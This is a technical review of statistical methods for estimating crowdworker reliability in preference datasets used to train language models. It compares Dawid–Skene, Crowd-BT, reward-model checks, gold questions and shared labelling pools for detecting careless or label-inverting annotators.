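Poor instructions can lower an annotator's estimated reliability. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labelled by 70 full-time crowdworkers, began with criteria for harmlessness that were later considered too simple. Changing them raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. A model that gives each person a single accuracy would average over the work done before and after the change, so someone who did most of their work in the first month could get a lower score than an equally careful colleague who joined later.

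High agreement is also hard to interpret when annotators have discussed the comparisons. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and 65–80% of the time otherwise. The formula turns 95% into an accuracy of 0.97, but it assumes that people err independently, which they don't when they have just discussed a comparison. OpenAI also gave its labelers a chat room to discuss difficult comparisons. This probably improves the labels, but it makes agreement less informative about each labeler's reliability.

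### A Dawid–Skene model on preference data

Huang and colleagues estimated a score for every annotator in MultiPref. The mean was 0.646, most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, and a long tail fell below 0.4.

It is tempting to read 0.646 as an accuracy and 0.5 as a coin toss, but the score is neither on that scale nor close to it. It is the average of three probabilities: of being right when the first response is better, when the two are tied and when the second is better. Somebody's use of ties therefore counts for a third of the score:

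| Behaviour | First is better | Tie | Second is better | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better response, never answers "tie" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Picks the better response 75% of the time, never answers "tie" | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Chooses among the three answers at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always answers "tie" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Inverts the answers of the second annotator | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

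An annotator who never misjudges which response is better but avoids ties can't score above 0.67. This limit matters in MultiPref because the fitted model inferred a tie for 29% of comparisons, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote.

The scores below 0.4 belong mainly to the people mentioned earlier, who labelled very few comparisons, so a score near 0.17 could reflect too few labels rather than sabotage. Somebody with ten labels would have seen about three comparisons that the model classes as ties, and a third of the score would depend on those three. Huang and colleagues don't give label counts for the low scorers, so it's unclear whether any of them labelled enough for a low score to be reliable evidence.

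The one-coin model gives an idea of how many labels an annotator would need. With four labels per comparison, no ties and peers with a known accuracy of 0.75, an honest annotator with MultiPref's average of 184 labels would have a standard error of about 0.05 in estimated accuracy. For an annotator with ten labels, it would be 0.20. About 21 labels would give the same precision as 50 in the project of 200. An annotator with an average number of labels who inverted every answer should therefore stand out clearly in MultiPref, but one who inverted one answer in ten would be only one standard error below an honest colleague.

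Huang and colleagues also argue that their scores don't penalise annotators who were given ambiguous comparisons, which seems only partly right. The model can treat an ambiguous comparison as a tie, but it doesn't measure difficulty separately. An annotator given many comparisons where one response is better but hard to identify could therefore still look less reliable than they are.

### Scores for positions instead of people

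In HelpSteer2, where positions in the record stood in for annotators, the six positions scored between 0.479 and 0.699, with a mean of 0.617. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that quality varies even within small, curated groups, and at one point they describe the data as coming from six annotators. But each score describes whatever mix of people filled that position, rather than a single annotator.

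With thousands of comparisons, all six positions should have had nearly the same score if the organisation had assigned people to them at random, so the differences suggest that the assignment wasn't random. Huang and colleagues also found that ratings were higher on average in the first three positions, and that the gaps between the two responses' ratings were larger in the next two and smallest in the last. Some positions may have been used more often for particular kinds of comparisons. For example, if a project asks for extra labels when the first few disagree, its later positions will contain harder comparisons. The size of the gaps may also affect the scores directly, since equal ratings count as ties and ties affect the score.

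Scores of this kind can help to weight the labels, but they can't identify a saboteur. If an annotator with a skill of 0.75 supplied 1% of the labels in a position and inverted every one, the position's average accuracy would fall by only 0.005. If the same labels were spread over all six positions, the effect on each would be even smaller.

On HelpSteer2, a DPO-trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 35.0% to 36.7% even though the reliability scores were for annotator positions rather than individual annotators, so such gains don't show that scores for individuals are accurate. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues also tried deleting the 4% of labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as a random guess. This alone raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from the full method, but it lowered the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

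Part of the remaining gain may come from dropping ambiguous comparisons. Training excludes ties, and the fitted model inferred more of them, which left 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177. The method did not help with every base model. With Qwen2.5, the DPO win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

When OpenAI left workers with poorer agreement out of its summary data, the reward model did not become more accurate, and including low-confidence labels was still better than omitting them. A possible explanation is that, under the one-coin model, anyone whose accuracy is above one half adds some information, and OpenAI had already screened its labelers and dismissed the weakest.

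### Older evidence from crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing researchers have tested these methods on real labels for much longer, usually on questions with known answers. Bonald and Combes used six public datasets, with questions on subjects including birds, dog breeds, smiles and search results, and reduced every question to two possible answers. The overlap in this table is the average for a pair of workers, calculated as if labels were spread evenly over the items. The last three columns give the share of wrong answers.

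| Dataset | Items | Labels per item | Labels per worker | Overlap | Majority vote | EM, spectral start | Triangular estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 108 | 39 | 108 | 108 | 24% | 28% | 18% |
| Dog | 807 | 10 | 74 | 6.2 | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Duchenne | 159 | 7.7 | 19 | 2.0 | 28% | 30% | 26% |
| RTE | 800 | 10 | 49 | 2.7 | 10% | 16% | 38% |
| Temp | 462 | 10 | 61 | 7.3 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
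| Web | 2,653 | 5.9 | 88 | 2.4 | 14% | 6% | 3% |

Bonald and Combes judged that no method clearly beat the majority vote except on the Bird and Web datasets. Even on Bird, triangular estimation's advantage over the majority vote is only six or seven items, and on Duchenne it is about three.

The failures on RTE were much larger. Annotators in this dataset judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority vote got 10% of the answers wrong. One of the eigenvector methods got 89% wrong, which looks like a nearly correct solution with the sign reversed, since flipping every answer would cut the error to 11%. The belief-propagation method of Karger, Oh and Shah got 50% wrong, no better than chance. But EM does beat the majority vote on RTE when it starts from that vote and runs until it converges, so the starting point and the number of rounds matter on real data too.

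Sparsity doesn't fully explain the pattern. Web and RTE have similar overlap between workers and about 430 peer labels per worker, yet the methods did very well on Web and badly on RTE. Bonald and Combes point to Web's high total number of labels and its busy workers. There may also be a group of workers who share many more items than most, which an average wouldn't show.

These results leave out annotators with fewer than ten labels, whose reliability is hardest to estimate. They can be a large part of a preference dataset. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants gave 821 usable judgements, or 9.4 each on average.

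The table gives the number of wrong answers, and Bonald and Combes say they had no information about the workers' true reliability. But the right answers are known, so one could measure each worker's accuracy and compare it with the estimate. Joglekar and colleagues checked their confidence intervals in a similar way. The check is weak for workers with few labels because their measured accuracy is also imprecise. For a worker with an accuracy of 0.75 and ten labels, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.14.

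A better test would take annotators with hundreds of labels, estimate each person's reliability from only ten of those labels, and compare the estimate with their accuracy on the rest. Repeating this with 20, 50 and 100 labels would show how quickly the estimates improve on real data, where accuracy varies and people may make the same mistakes. MultiPref has no known answers, so there the estimates could only be compared with those from all of a person's labels, which would test whether the scores are stable but not whether they are correct.

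## What can be learned when every comparison is labelled once?

Some preference datasets, such as Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, have only one label per comparison. If the project of 200 annotators worked that way, each would still label 50 comparisons, but all 10,000 comparisons would be different (r = 1) and nobody would have a peer label. Single labels carry no information about anybody's reliability if every comparison is unrelated to all the others. But real comparisons have things in common. If most annotators prefer working code to broken code, a label in favour of broken code is suspicious even when nobody else has seen that prompt. The same responses or language models may also appear in many comparisons. An organisation can use either kind of structure to estimate reliability without overlapping labels.

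### Comparing annotators with a trained model

With only one label per comparison, EM alone can't use this structure and returns whatever accuracies it starts from. If an annotator's current estimated accuracy is p, the E-step assigns each of their labels a probability p of being right, and the M-step averages these probabilities and gets p again. If EM starts from the majority vote, which here is just the single label, it estimates every annotator's accuracy as 100%.

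Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, replaced EM's inferred answers with the predictions of a classifier. They assume that an item's right answer depends on its content in a way that the classifier can learn. With one label per item, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on all the labels, as if they were right.
2. Use the classifier to predict an answer for every item, and treat the predictions as the truth.
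3. For each annotator, count how often they gave each label for each predicted answer. These shares form the annotator's confusion matrix.
4. From the label and the confusion matrix of the person who gave it, calculate how probable each possible answer is for each item.
5. Retrain the classifier with a corrected loss. (The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction.) The corrected loss averages the penalties under each possible answer, weighted by the probabilities from step 4.
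6. Repeat from step 2. Two rounds of training were enough in their experiments.

If the two answers are equally common and the annotator follows the one-coin model, step 5 gives a weight of p to the recorded label and 1 − p to its opposite. A random clicker's label therefore supports both answers equally, and a label from an annotator with an accuracy of 0.25 counts mainly as evidence for the opposite answer.

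This works only if the classifier doesn't memorise its training labels. It has to fit the right labels well and the wrong ones badly, so that when its prediction differs from a label, the label is usually wrong. That is plausible when the labelling errors are random, because a classifier mostly learns patterns.

Khetan and colleagues tested the algorithm on image recognition, with networks that are small by current standards. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, they simulated 1,000 workers. In the simplest version, each worker was either always right or guessed. Each worker gave about 1,200 labels, too few to estimate a confusion matrix for all 1,000 classes, so the workers were set to confuse a class with at most nine others. They kept the total at 1.2 million labels and varied the number per image from one to nine, so at nine labels per image only about 133,000 images were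 labelled. The classifier made the fewest errors with one label per image.

For MS-COCO, a set of photographs, they used the original workers' labels, which recorded which of 80 kinds of object each photograph contained. About nine workers had labelled each image. After training on all the labels for 35,000 images, the classifiers had these F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections, with 1 as the maximum):

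| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| EM | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues' algorithm | 0.451 |
| The dataset's final, corrected annotations | 0.512 |

The algorithm was barely better than EM with nine labels per image, but its advantage was larger with few labels per image. When the total was limited to 35,000 labels, one label per image again gave the best classifier.

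These scores measure the classifier, not the estimates for individual workers. An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with 100 simulated workers comes closest to checking those estimates. With one label per image, the algorithm did almost as well as a version that used the workers' true confusion matrices. Khetan and colleagues infer that it had recovered the matrices accurately, which is reasonable but indirect. Each worker gave about 500 labels, and none of the simulated workers was adversarial.

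### When one label each beats repeated labels

Khetan and colleagues also proved a theorem about how to spend a fixed number of labels. If all annotators have the same accuracy p, two answers are possible and there are enough labels, their upper bound on the classifier's avoidable error is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where r is the number of labels per item and β is the average weight that step 5 gives to the wrong answer. Collecting more labels per item lowers β but leaves fewer items to learn from, which is why √r appears. With one label per item, β is 2p(1 − p) and the whole expression becomes 1/θ².

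One label per item gives the smallest bound if p is at least 0.825. For the project's honest annotators, with p = 0.75, the expression is 4.0 with one label, 3.5 with two and 3.3 with four, so repeated labels give a smaller bound. But these are upper bounds, not actual errors, and in the experiments one label per item was best even for much less accurate workers. The argument also assumes that new items cost almost nothing, which is roughly true of preference data because a language model can generate as many pairs of responses as the organisation wants.

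The theorem also covers the estimated confusion matrices, but only if each annotator provides at least 4,096 × ln(64m/δ) labels, where m is the number of annotators and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 200 annotators and δ = 0.05, that is about 51,000 labels each. Even with unlimited labels, the classifier's mistakes would keep the bound on the error in an annotator's matrix at 2e/(½ − e), where e is the share of items the classifier gets wrong. This bound is 0.04 when e is 1%, but 2 when e is 25%, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

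### A reward model as a peer

With preference data, a reward model can take the classifier's place. If its pick is the response it scores higher, it's like a peer who has labelled every comparison. If its reliability is θ_M and its errors are independent of annotator i's, the two agree with probability (1 + θᵢθ_M)/2, by the identity from the first section. The table applies this to the project's honest and inverting annotators, with the same error rates as in the earlier tests:

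| Reward model's accuracy | Agrees with an honest annotator | Agrees with an inverting one | Standard error of an honest annotator's accuracy, 50 labels | Labels needed to catch an inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 45% | 0.352 | 470 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.137 | 72 |
| 90% | 70% | 30% | 0.081 | 25 |
| 100% | 75% | 25% | 0.061 | 15 |

A reward model with an accuracy of 75% would thus provide exactly as much information about an annotator as one honest peer label on every comparison. The organisation could collect one label per comparison and still judge its annotators as precisely as if it had collected two. A reward model might be even more informative, because it can be more accurate than the people whose labels it learned from if their errors are scattered enough to cancel out.

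The standard errors in the table assume that the organisation knows the reward model's accuracy, which can't be estimated from single labels. As with the contractors and in-house reviewers, the interaction graph has no odd cycle, because the annotators share comparisons only with the model. Khetan and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the predictions as the truth, but with a reward model that is right 75% of the time, this would give an accuracy estimate of 0.625 for an honest annotator and 0.375 for an inverter.

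The organisation could instead measure the reward model's accuracy on some gold comparisons and use that figure to estimate every annotator's reliability. To find an inverter, it only needs to know that the model is right more than half the time.

### When the reference has learned from the suspect

All of this depends on the reward model's errors being independent of the annotator's, which is doubtful because the model learned from the annotator's own labels.

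The simplest problem is memorisation. Suppose a reward model reproduces 40% of its training labels from memory, right or wrong, and has an accuracy of 75% on the others, with independent errors. It then agrees with an inverting annotator on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 62.5% of comparisons, which is the rate the organisation would expect for an honest one. Correcting for a model accuracy of 75% would give the inverter an estimated accuracy of 75%. Honest annotators would get 105%, an impossible value that should at least alert the organisation. A model that had memorised every label would agree with every annotator all the time, so its agreement rates could not be used to tell annotators apart.

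To prevent this, the organisation can score annotators only on comparisons that weren't in the training data. The proof by Khetan and colleagues similarly assumes fresh items for each step, although their algorithm as stated makes predictions for the items it was trained on.

Holding out random comparisons isn't enough if the saboteur inverts every answer on one topic. The saboteur's other labels on that topic remain in the training data, so the reward model may learn the inverted preference and apply it to the held-out comparisons. It is safer to leave out everything the annotator labelled. To avoid 200 training runs, the organisation could divide the annotators into ten groups of 20, train ten reward models that each leave out one group, and score each group with the model trained without its labels. Each model would still have 9,000 labels to train on. Two saboteurs working together could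 still protect each other if they were in different groups.

Leaving annotators out fails when one person supplied most of the data on a subject. Suppose 1,000 comparisons concern a specialised field of medicine, and one annotator labels 800 of them and inverts every answer, while honest annotators label the other 200. The average reliability of these labels is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3. A reward model trained on all 1,000 labels will probably learn the inverted preference, so the honest annotators will appear to be the ones inverting their answers.

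If the organisation leaves out the 800 labels, the model has only 200 labels on the subject, plus whatever carries over from other subjects. If its accuracy on the subject is 55%, its predictions will match an honest annotator's labels 52.5% of the time and an inverter's 47.5% of the time. Telling the two apart would take about 1,900 labels on the subject, more than the suspect has given. If training on other subjects keeps the model's accuracy at 75%, 72 labels would be enough. This method should therefore be much better at catching somebody who rewards rude or incoherent answers than somebody who rewards subtle medical errors.

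The busiest workers in Anthropic's data gave about 6,500 labels each. That many labels would give about an 86% chance of catching a worker who inverted a tenth of them, assuming an independent reward model with 75% accuracy and honest workers who are all equally skilled. But the workers also wrote their side of the conversations, so a worker's favourite subjects may appear mainly in that worker's own data.

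Other kinds of dependence remain even if the organisation trains the reward model without any of an annotator's labels. If most annotators favour long responses, the reward model will favour them too. It will then agree with those annotators when they are wrong, and an annotator who ignores length will look less reliable than they are. As with human peers, the organisation would also have to estimate the honest match rate separately for each subject.

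Data with overlapping labels could show how much these problems matter. MultiPref has four labels on each comparison. One could keep a single label from each, which would leave about 46 per annotator, and train reward models with groups of annotators held out. One could then compare the resulting scores with scores based on the other three labels. This test wouldn't detect biases that all the annotators share, because those would inflate both sets of scores.

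### Options that recur in many comparisons

Single labels can also be checked against one another when the same response appears in more than one comparison. Suppose three annotators each compare two of three responses to the same prompt. The first prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C and the third prefers C to A. No ranking fits all three labels, even though each comparison was labelled only once. One such cycle doesn't show who is wrong, but an annotator whose labels often contradict the ranking that fits everyone else's labels is probably unreliable.

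The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise by giving each option a strength s, which takes the place of a reward model's score. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a quality η for each annotator, in a model they call Crowd-BT. Annotator k prefers option i to option j with probability

ηₖ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(sⱼ − sᵢ).

The annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability η and reports the opposite otherwise. If η is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary model. If it is ½, the labels are random, and if it is 0, they are inverted. Writing θₖ = 2ηₖ − 1 and m = 2σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) − 1 turns the formula into

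(1 + θₖm)/2,

which is the agreement identity again. The ranking plays the part of a peer whose reliability m depends on the gap between the two options. When their strengths are nearly equal, m is close to zero and the label reveals almost nothing about the annotator.

Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternating between finding the best strengths for the current qualities and finding the best qualities for the current strengths. They add an imaginary option that has won once and lost once against every real one. Without it, some strengths could grow without limit, for example if one group of options never lost to the rest.

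The ranking has the same sign ambiguity as the one-coin model, so Chen and colleagues suggest starting with η = 1 for every annotator if most of them are good. In a simulation where the average η was only ⅓, this starting point put 11% of pairs in the right order. Starting from each annotator's score on five gold pairs raised that to 90%.

In another of their simulations, 100 annotators labelled 4,000 different pairs drawn from 100 objects, with one label per pair. The correlation between estimated and true quality was about 0.95, almost the same as when ten annotators labelled each of 400 pairs. The single labels also produced a better ranking, with up to 95.5% of pairs in the right order compared with about 89%.

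Two conditions helped produce this result with only about 40 labels per annotator, fewer than in the project of 200. Each object appeared in about 80 comparisons, so the ranking was an excellent reference. The annotators' accuracies also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the standard deviation were 0.05 around a mean of 0.75, even accuracy estimates made by comparing all 40 labels with the right answers would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the annotators' true accuracies.

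Chen and colleagues' real data consisted of 12,728 judgements by 624 people about which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Crowd-BT also estimated that about half the annotators were perfect, but people gave only 20 labels each on average, so some of those estimates probably reflect luck. Chen and colleagues used the texts' official reading levels to check the ranking but not the annotators.

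Whether preference data has this structure depends on how the organisation collects it. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, a paper from 2026, describes a suitable dataset. Each pair was labelled by one crowdworker, but the same arguments recur in different pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model can rank them. If every prompt has just two responses, however, each response appears in only one comparison, and its estimated strength gives no information about any other label. For items to recur, the organisation would have to either generate more responses per prompt and give the resulting pairs to different annotators, or rank the language models that wrote the responses instead.

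### Estimating reliability from single labels in recent work

Several recent papers extend these rankings. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds rater quality and prior distributions to a Bradley–Terry model. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares models that give little weight to annotators whose choices are nearly random.

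*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models an annotator as preferring option i to option j with probability σ(β(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where r is an option's reward and β is the annotator's quality, from −1 for an adversary to 1 for an ideal annotator. An annotator with β = 0.5 errs mostly on close comparisons, and is wrong only about 5% of the time when the rewards differ by 6. In Crowd-BT, by contrast, an annotator with η = 0.75 makes about one mistake in four even when the better option is obvious, as a careless person might.

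Shejole and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards because multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing every β by the same constant leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Their theoretical guarantee needs a number of comparisons proportional to the number of workers times the number of items. In their larger real dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two people looked older. That product is about 37 million for this dataset, which has about 250,000 comparisons.

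On that dataset, their method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The difference became large only when they added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the pool, some of whom inverted their answers. For these experiments they report only how well the items were ranked, even though they knew which workers they had added. Their model also fits a free reward parameter for each item instead of predicting the reward from text, and they leave the extension to RLHF for future work.

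*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) works with a language model, but it estimates a reliability for each comparison instead of each annotator. Because each label has its own unknown weight, the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and penalise departures from that assumption. If all of an annotator's comparisons had to share one weight, the formula would become Crowd-BT with a reward model's scores in place of freely fitted response strengths. This version would not need responses to recur, but it would bring back the circularity, because the same labels would train the reward model and determine the weights.

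Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, avoid the circularity by choosing which models write the responses. Their setting is a chatbot that sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. They propose generating the answers with two models, one known to be better. If people who pay attention prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

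½ + η(μ − ½).

This is the formula for class imbalance from the second section, with m = 2μ − 1. A user's choices again determine only a product, so Cai and Li assume μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. EM then estimates how attentiveness varies among users, and each user's record gives a probability distribution for their η.

For one pair of open models, μ is estimated at 0.74, which makes m 0.48. Knowing which model wrote which answer is then almost as informative as a label from an honest peer, whose reliability is 0.5.

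Cai and Li did check their method against known attentiveness, but only with simulated users. It identified the more attentive half of them better as μ rose from 0.6 to 0.9, and knowing μ exactly made little difference. They also trained language models on labels from 400 simulated users, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original one:

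| μ | All users' labels | After removing users who seemed inattentive | After removing users who really were inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good (μ = 0.5), users' choices contain no information about their attentiveness, so removing users didn't help. A very large gap in quality makes attentiveness easy to measure, but Cai and Li warn that such unequal pairs can make the training worse.

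They also restrict η to values between 0 and 1, so an annotator who inverts every answer would look like someone who clicks at random. Allowing negative values would fix this for a saboteur who inverts at a constant rate. But a saboteur who can tell when one answer is plainly worse could judge those comparisons honestly and invert only the close ones, where the choice between the two models gives the least information about the annotator.

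## Where should a limited number of extra labels go?

In the project of 200, counting matches with peers identifies a full inverter about 70% of the time and a random clicker about 10% of the time. Getting better evidence usually takes labels that could have covered new comparisons. How many it takes depends on which comparisons get the extra labels and which annotators give them.

### More labels on fewer comparisons

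Suppose the organisation still collects 10,000 labels, 50 per annotator, but puts three labels on each comparison instead of two. It then covers 3,333 comparisons instead of 5,000, and can compare each label with two peer labels.

Let m be the reliability of the peers' combined verdict on a comparison. An annotator with reliability θ matches that verdict with probability (1 + θm)/2, and for a known answer m is 1. Relative to a known answer, the information that one label gives about θ is

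m²(1 − θ²)/(1 − θ²m²),

which is close to m² when θ is small. For peers with an accuracy of 0.75, the average m² is:

- with one peer, 0.5² = 0.25;
- with two peers, 0.625 × 0.8² = 0.40, because they agree 62.5% of the time and are then right with probability 0.9 (m = 0.8), and otherwise cancel out (m = 0);
- with three peers, 0.4375 × 0.93² + 0.5625 × 0.5² = 0.52, because a two-to-one split is worth the same as a single peer.

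| Labels per comparison | Comparisons covered | Information per label, approximate | Exact, for an honest annotator | Labels per annotator needed to catch a full inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 72 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 0.40 | 0.36 | About 40 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.52 | 0.47 | About 30 |

Three peers labelling the same item provide about twice as much information about an annotator's reliability as one peer does. The gain is less than threefold because they are all judging the same unknown answer, so a second peer often only confirms the first. No number of peers can provide more information than knowing the correct answer would.

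Even so, with 50 labels per annotator, the third label raises the chance of catching a full inverter in this project from 71% to about 96%, but it means giving up a third of the comparisons. In their review of earlier work, Khetan and colleagues say that whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the annotators' accuracy, the cost of new comparisons and the flexibility of the trained model. They also say that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item.

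An organisation can also wait for the first two labels before deciding whether to buy a third. *PrivacyAlign* collected at least two labels for each training item and three for each test item, and collected more when annotators disagreed without a clear majority. This is efficient for inferring answers, because a third label can't change the majority when the first two agree. Among honest annotators, only 37.5% of comparisons would need a third label. When the first two annotators disagree, a third label gives about twice as much information about each of them as it would on a random comparison. But it gives no information about the person who provides it, since the other two labels cancel out.

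### Comparisons with known answers

A gold comparison checks an annotator against a known answer and uses only one label. With the same error rates as the peer-label test, it takes about 15 gold comparisons to detect a full inverter (19 by the exact binomial calculation), 63 to detect somebody who clicks at random and 1,480 to detect somebody who inverts a tenth of their labels. The whole project has only 10,000 labels, and testing all 200 annotators would take about 3,000 to detect full inverters, 12,600 to detect random clickers and 296,000 to detect people who invert a tenth of their labels.

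These numbers depend on the gold answers being right. Cai and Li point out that preference data often has no ground truth, so an organisation has to look for comparisons that do have a clear answer. One way is to keep collecting labels on a comparison until one response is far enough ahead. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes adjusting the number of workers as labels come in, and mentions creating gold questions as a common application. Under the one-coin model, if honest annotators label a comparison until one response leads by four votes, that response is correct 98.8% of the time, and reaching that lead takes about eight labels on average.

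Liu, Cai and colleagues instead use a reward model to choose the comparisons. They take those where the model's predicted preference probability is furthest from one half, and suggest that experts filter these further. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. The expert filtering matters because, if gold answers were right only 90% of the time, catching a full inverter would take 25 comparisons instead of 15.

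Detecting saboteurs takes fewer labels than the calculations above suggest if the gold comparisons are easy. If honest annotators get 95% of these comparisons right, four labels are enough to detect a saboteur who inverts every answer, and about 155 are enough to detect one who inverts a tenth of them. But this holds only if the saboteur inverts easy comparisons as often as hard ones.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were checks that determined a bonus. For half the participants, the checks looked like any other comparison. For the rest, the same two prompts included an instruction to pick a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the other seven comparisons:

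| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like any other comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells the annotator what to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking checks separated careful from careless people slightly better, but with 45 people per condition and seven comparisons each, the difference of four percentage points between the two gaps could easily be chance. Nobody in the experiment was known to be a saboteur, and a saboteur who wanted to stay in the project would follow the instruction.

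The number of gold comparisons an organisation needs also depends on their purpose. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb, from work on estimating quantities such as prices, that the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. For an annotator with 50 labels, that is seven. With seven, a test that wrongly flags at most one honest annotator in 1,000 catches 13% of full inverters.

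*Cheaper and Better* (Li and Liu, 2015) used ten control questions per worker to choose whom to hire. Workers score higher the further their accuracy is from one half in either direction, minus a penalty for uncertainty. In a simulation with 31 workers, selecting by this score produced a team of fewer than ten, whose weighted votes were more accurate than those of larger groups of top scorers. Ten questions can be enough to choose a good team, but a test based on them would detect only 53% of full inverters.

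### When annotators recognise the checks

Reusing gold comparisons saves staff time but makes them easier to spot. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* warns that workers can identify gold questions from a small pool when they recur. Suppose each annotator in the project gets 15 gold comparisons drawn from a pool of 30. Two annotators will then share 7.5 gold comparisons on average, but only about 0.25 ordinary ones. If they compare notes, any prompt they both remember has about a 97% chance of being a gold comparison. The organisation would need a pool of about 900 gold comparisons to bring this down to 50%.

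A full inverter who recognises half the golden questions and answers those honestly scores like a random clicker, so catching them takes 63 golden questions instead of 15. If the inverter recognises every golden question, no number is enough. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of golden questions, up to about a hundred, partly because a small set is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

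Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test, aiming just above the pass mark if there is a bonus for passing. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the role of luck in who gets the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. If annotators' behaviour were fixed, it would shrink exponentially.

An organisation can check labels after the fact, so that annotators can't recognise the test comparisons while labelling. A staff member picks some of an annotator's finished comparisons at random, decides the right answers without seeing the labels, and then compares them with the annotator's labels. But each staff decision checks only the one or two people who labelled that comparison, whereas a reused gold comparison can check all 200 annotators.

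Gold comparisons can also help distinguish confused annotators from malicious ones. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that they can be used as training questions that give workers feedback. An annotator who has mixed up the buttons should improve after feedback, but the organisation then has to replace the comparisons it has revealed.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated comparisons need neither peers nor known answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose inserting some of an annotator's comparisons a second time and counting how often the two labels agree. If the annotator judges a share η of comparisons carefully, the expected agreement is

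½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how inconsistent even a careful annotator is. In their model, this is at least as informative as an expert's labels when 1 − δ is at least c̄, the strength of the agreement between the annotator's and the expert's preferences. The method did well in their calculations on datasets where most comparisons were close calls, because a person can have a stable preference even when the population is split.

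Annotators aren't very consistent in practice. If honest annotators repeated their choices 68% of the time, the rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, detecting a random clicker would take about 134 repeated comparisons, compared with 63 gold ones. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. The researchers recommend adding small sets of repeated items to preference datasets, most of which have none.

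Asking annotators to label the same item again cannot detect someone who inverts every label. In the one-coin model, such a person agrees with their own earlier label 62.5% of the time, exactly as often as an honest annotator. Repeats can therefore check for carelessness, but they are not evidence of honesty.

### One pool for everybody

The organisation can have every annotator label the same small pool of comparisons and have one annotator label each of the others, rather than spreading the extra labels across the whole dataset. If 200 honest annotators label a comparison, their majority answer is almost certainly right under the one-coin model, so it can serve as a gold label without a staff member having to decide the answer.

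A pool of 15 costs 15 × 200 = 3,000 labels. Each annotator has 35 labels left, which cover another 7,000 comparisons. The table compares this with scattered overlap, using the normal approximation throughout:

| How each annotator's 50 labels are used | Distinct comparisons | Chance of catching a full inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels on every comparison | 5,000 | 71% |
| Three labels on every comparison | 3,333 | 96% |
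| 15 in the pool, 35 labelled once | 7,015 | 92% |
| 20 in the pool, 30 labelled once | 6,020 | 98% |

The approximation overestimates how many inverters short tests catch. By exact calculation, the pool of 15 catches 85% of inverters and the pool of 20 catches 96%, compared with 70% when every comparison gets two labels. Both pools also cover more comparisons.

Scattered overlap is less efficient than a shared pool because it spreads labels over many comparisons without making any answer certain. Compared with labelling everything once, getting as much evidence about reliability as one known answer would give means covering 2.5 fewer comparisons when each gets two labels, and 1.9 fewer when each gets three. With a pool that everybody labels, it means covering about one fewer.

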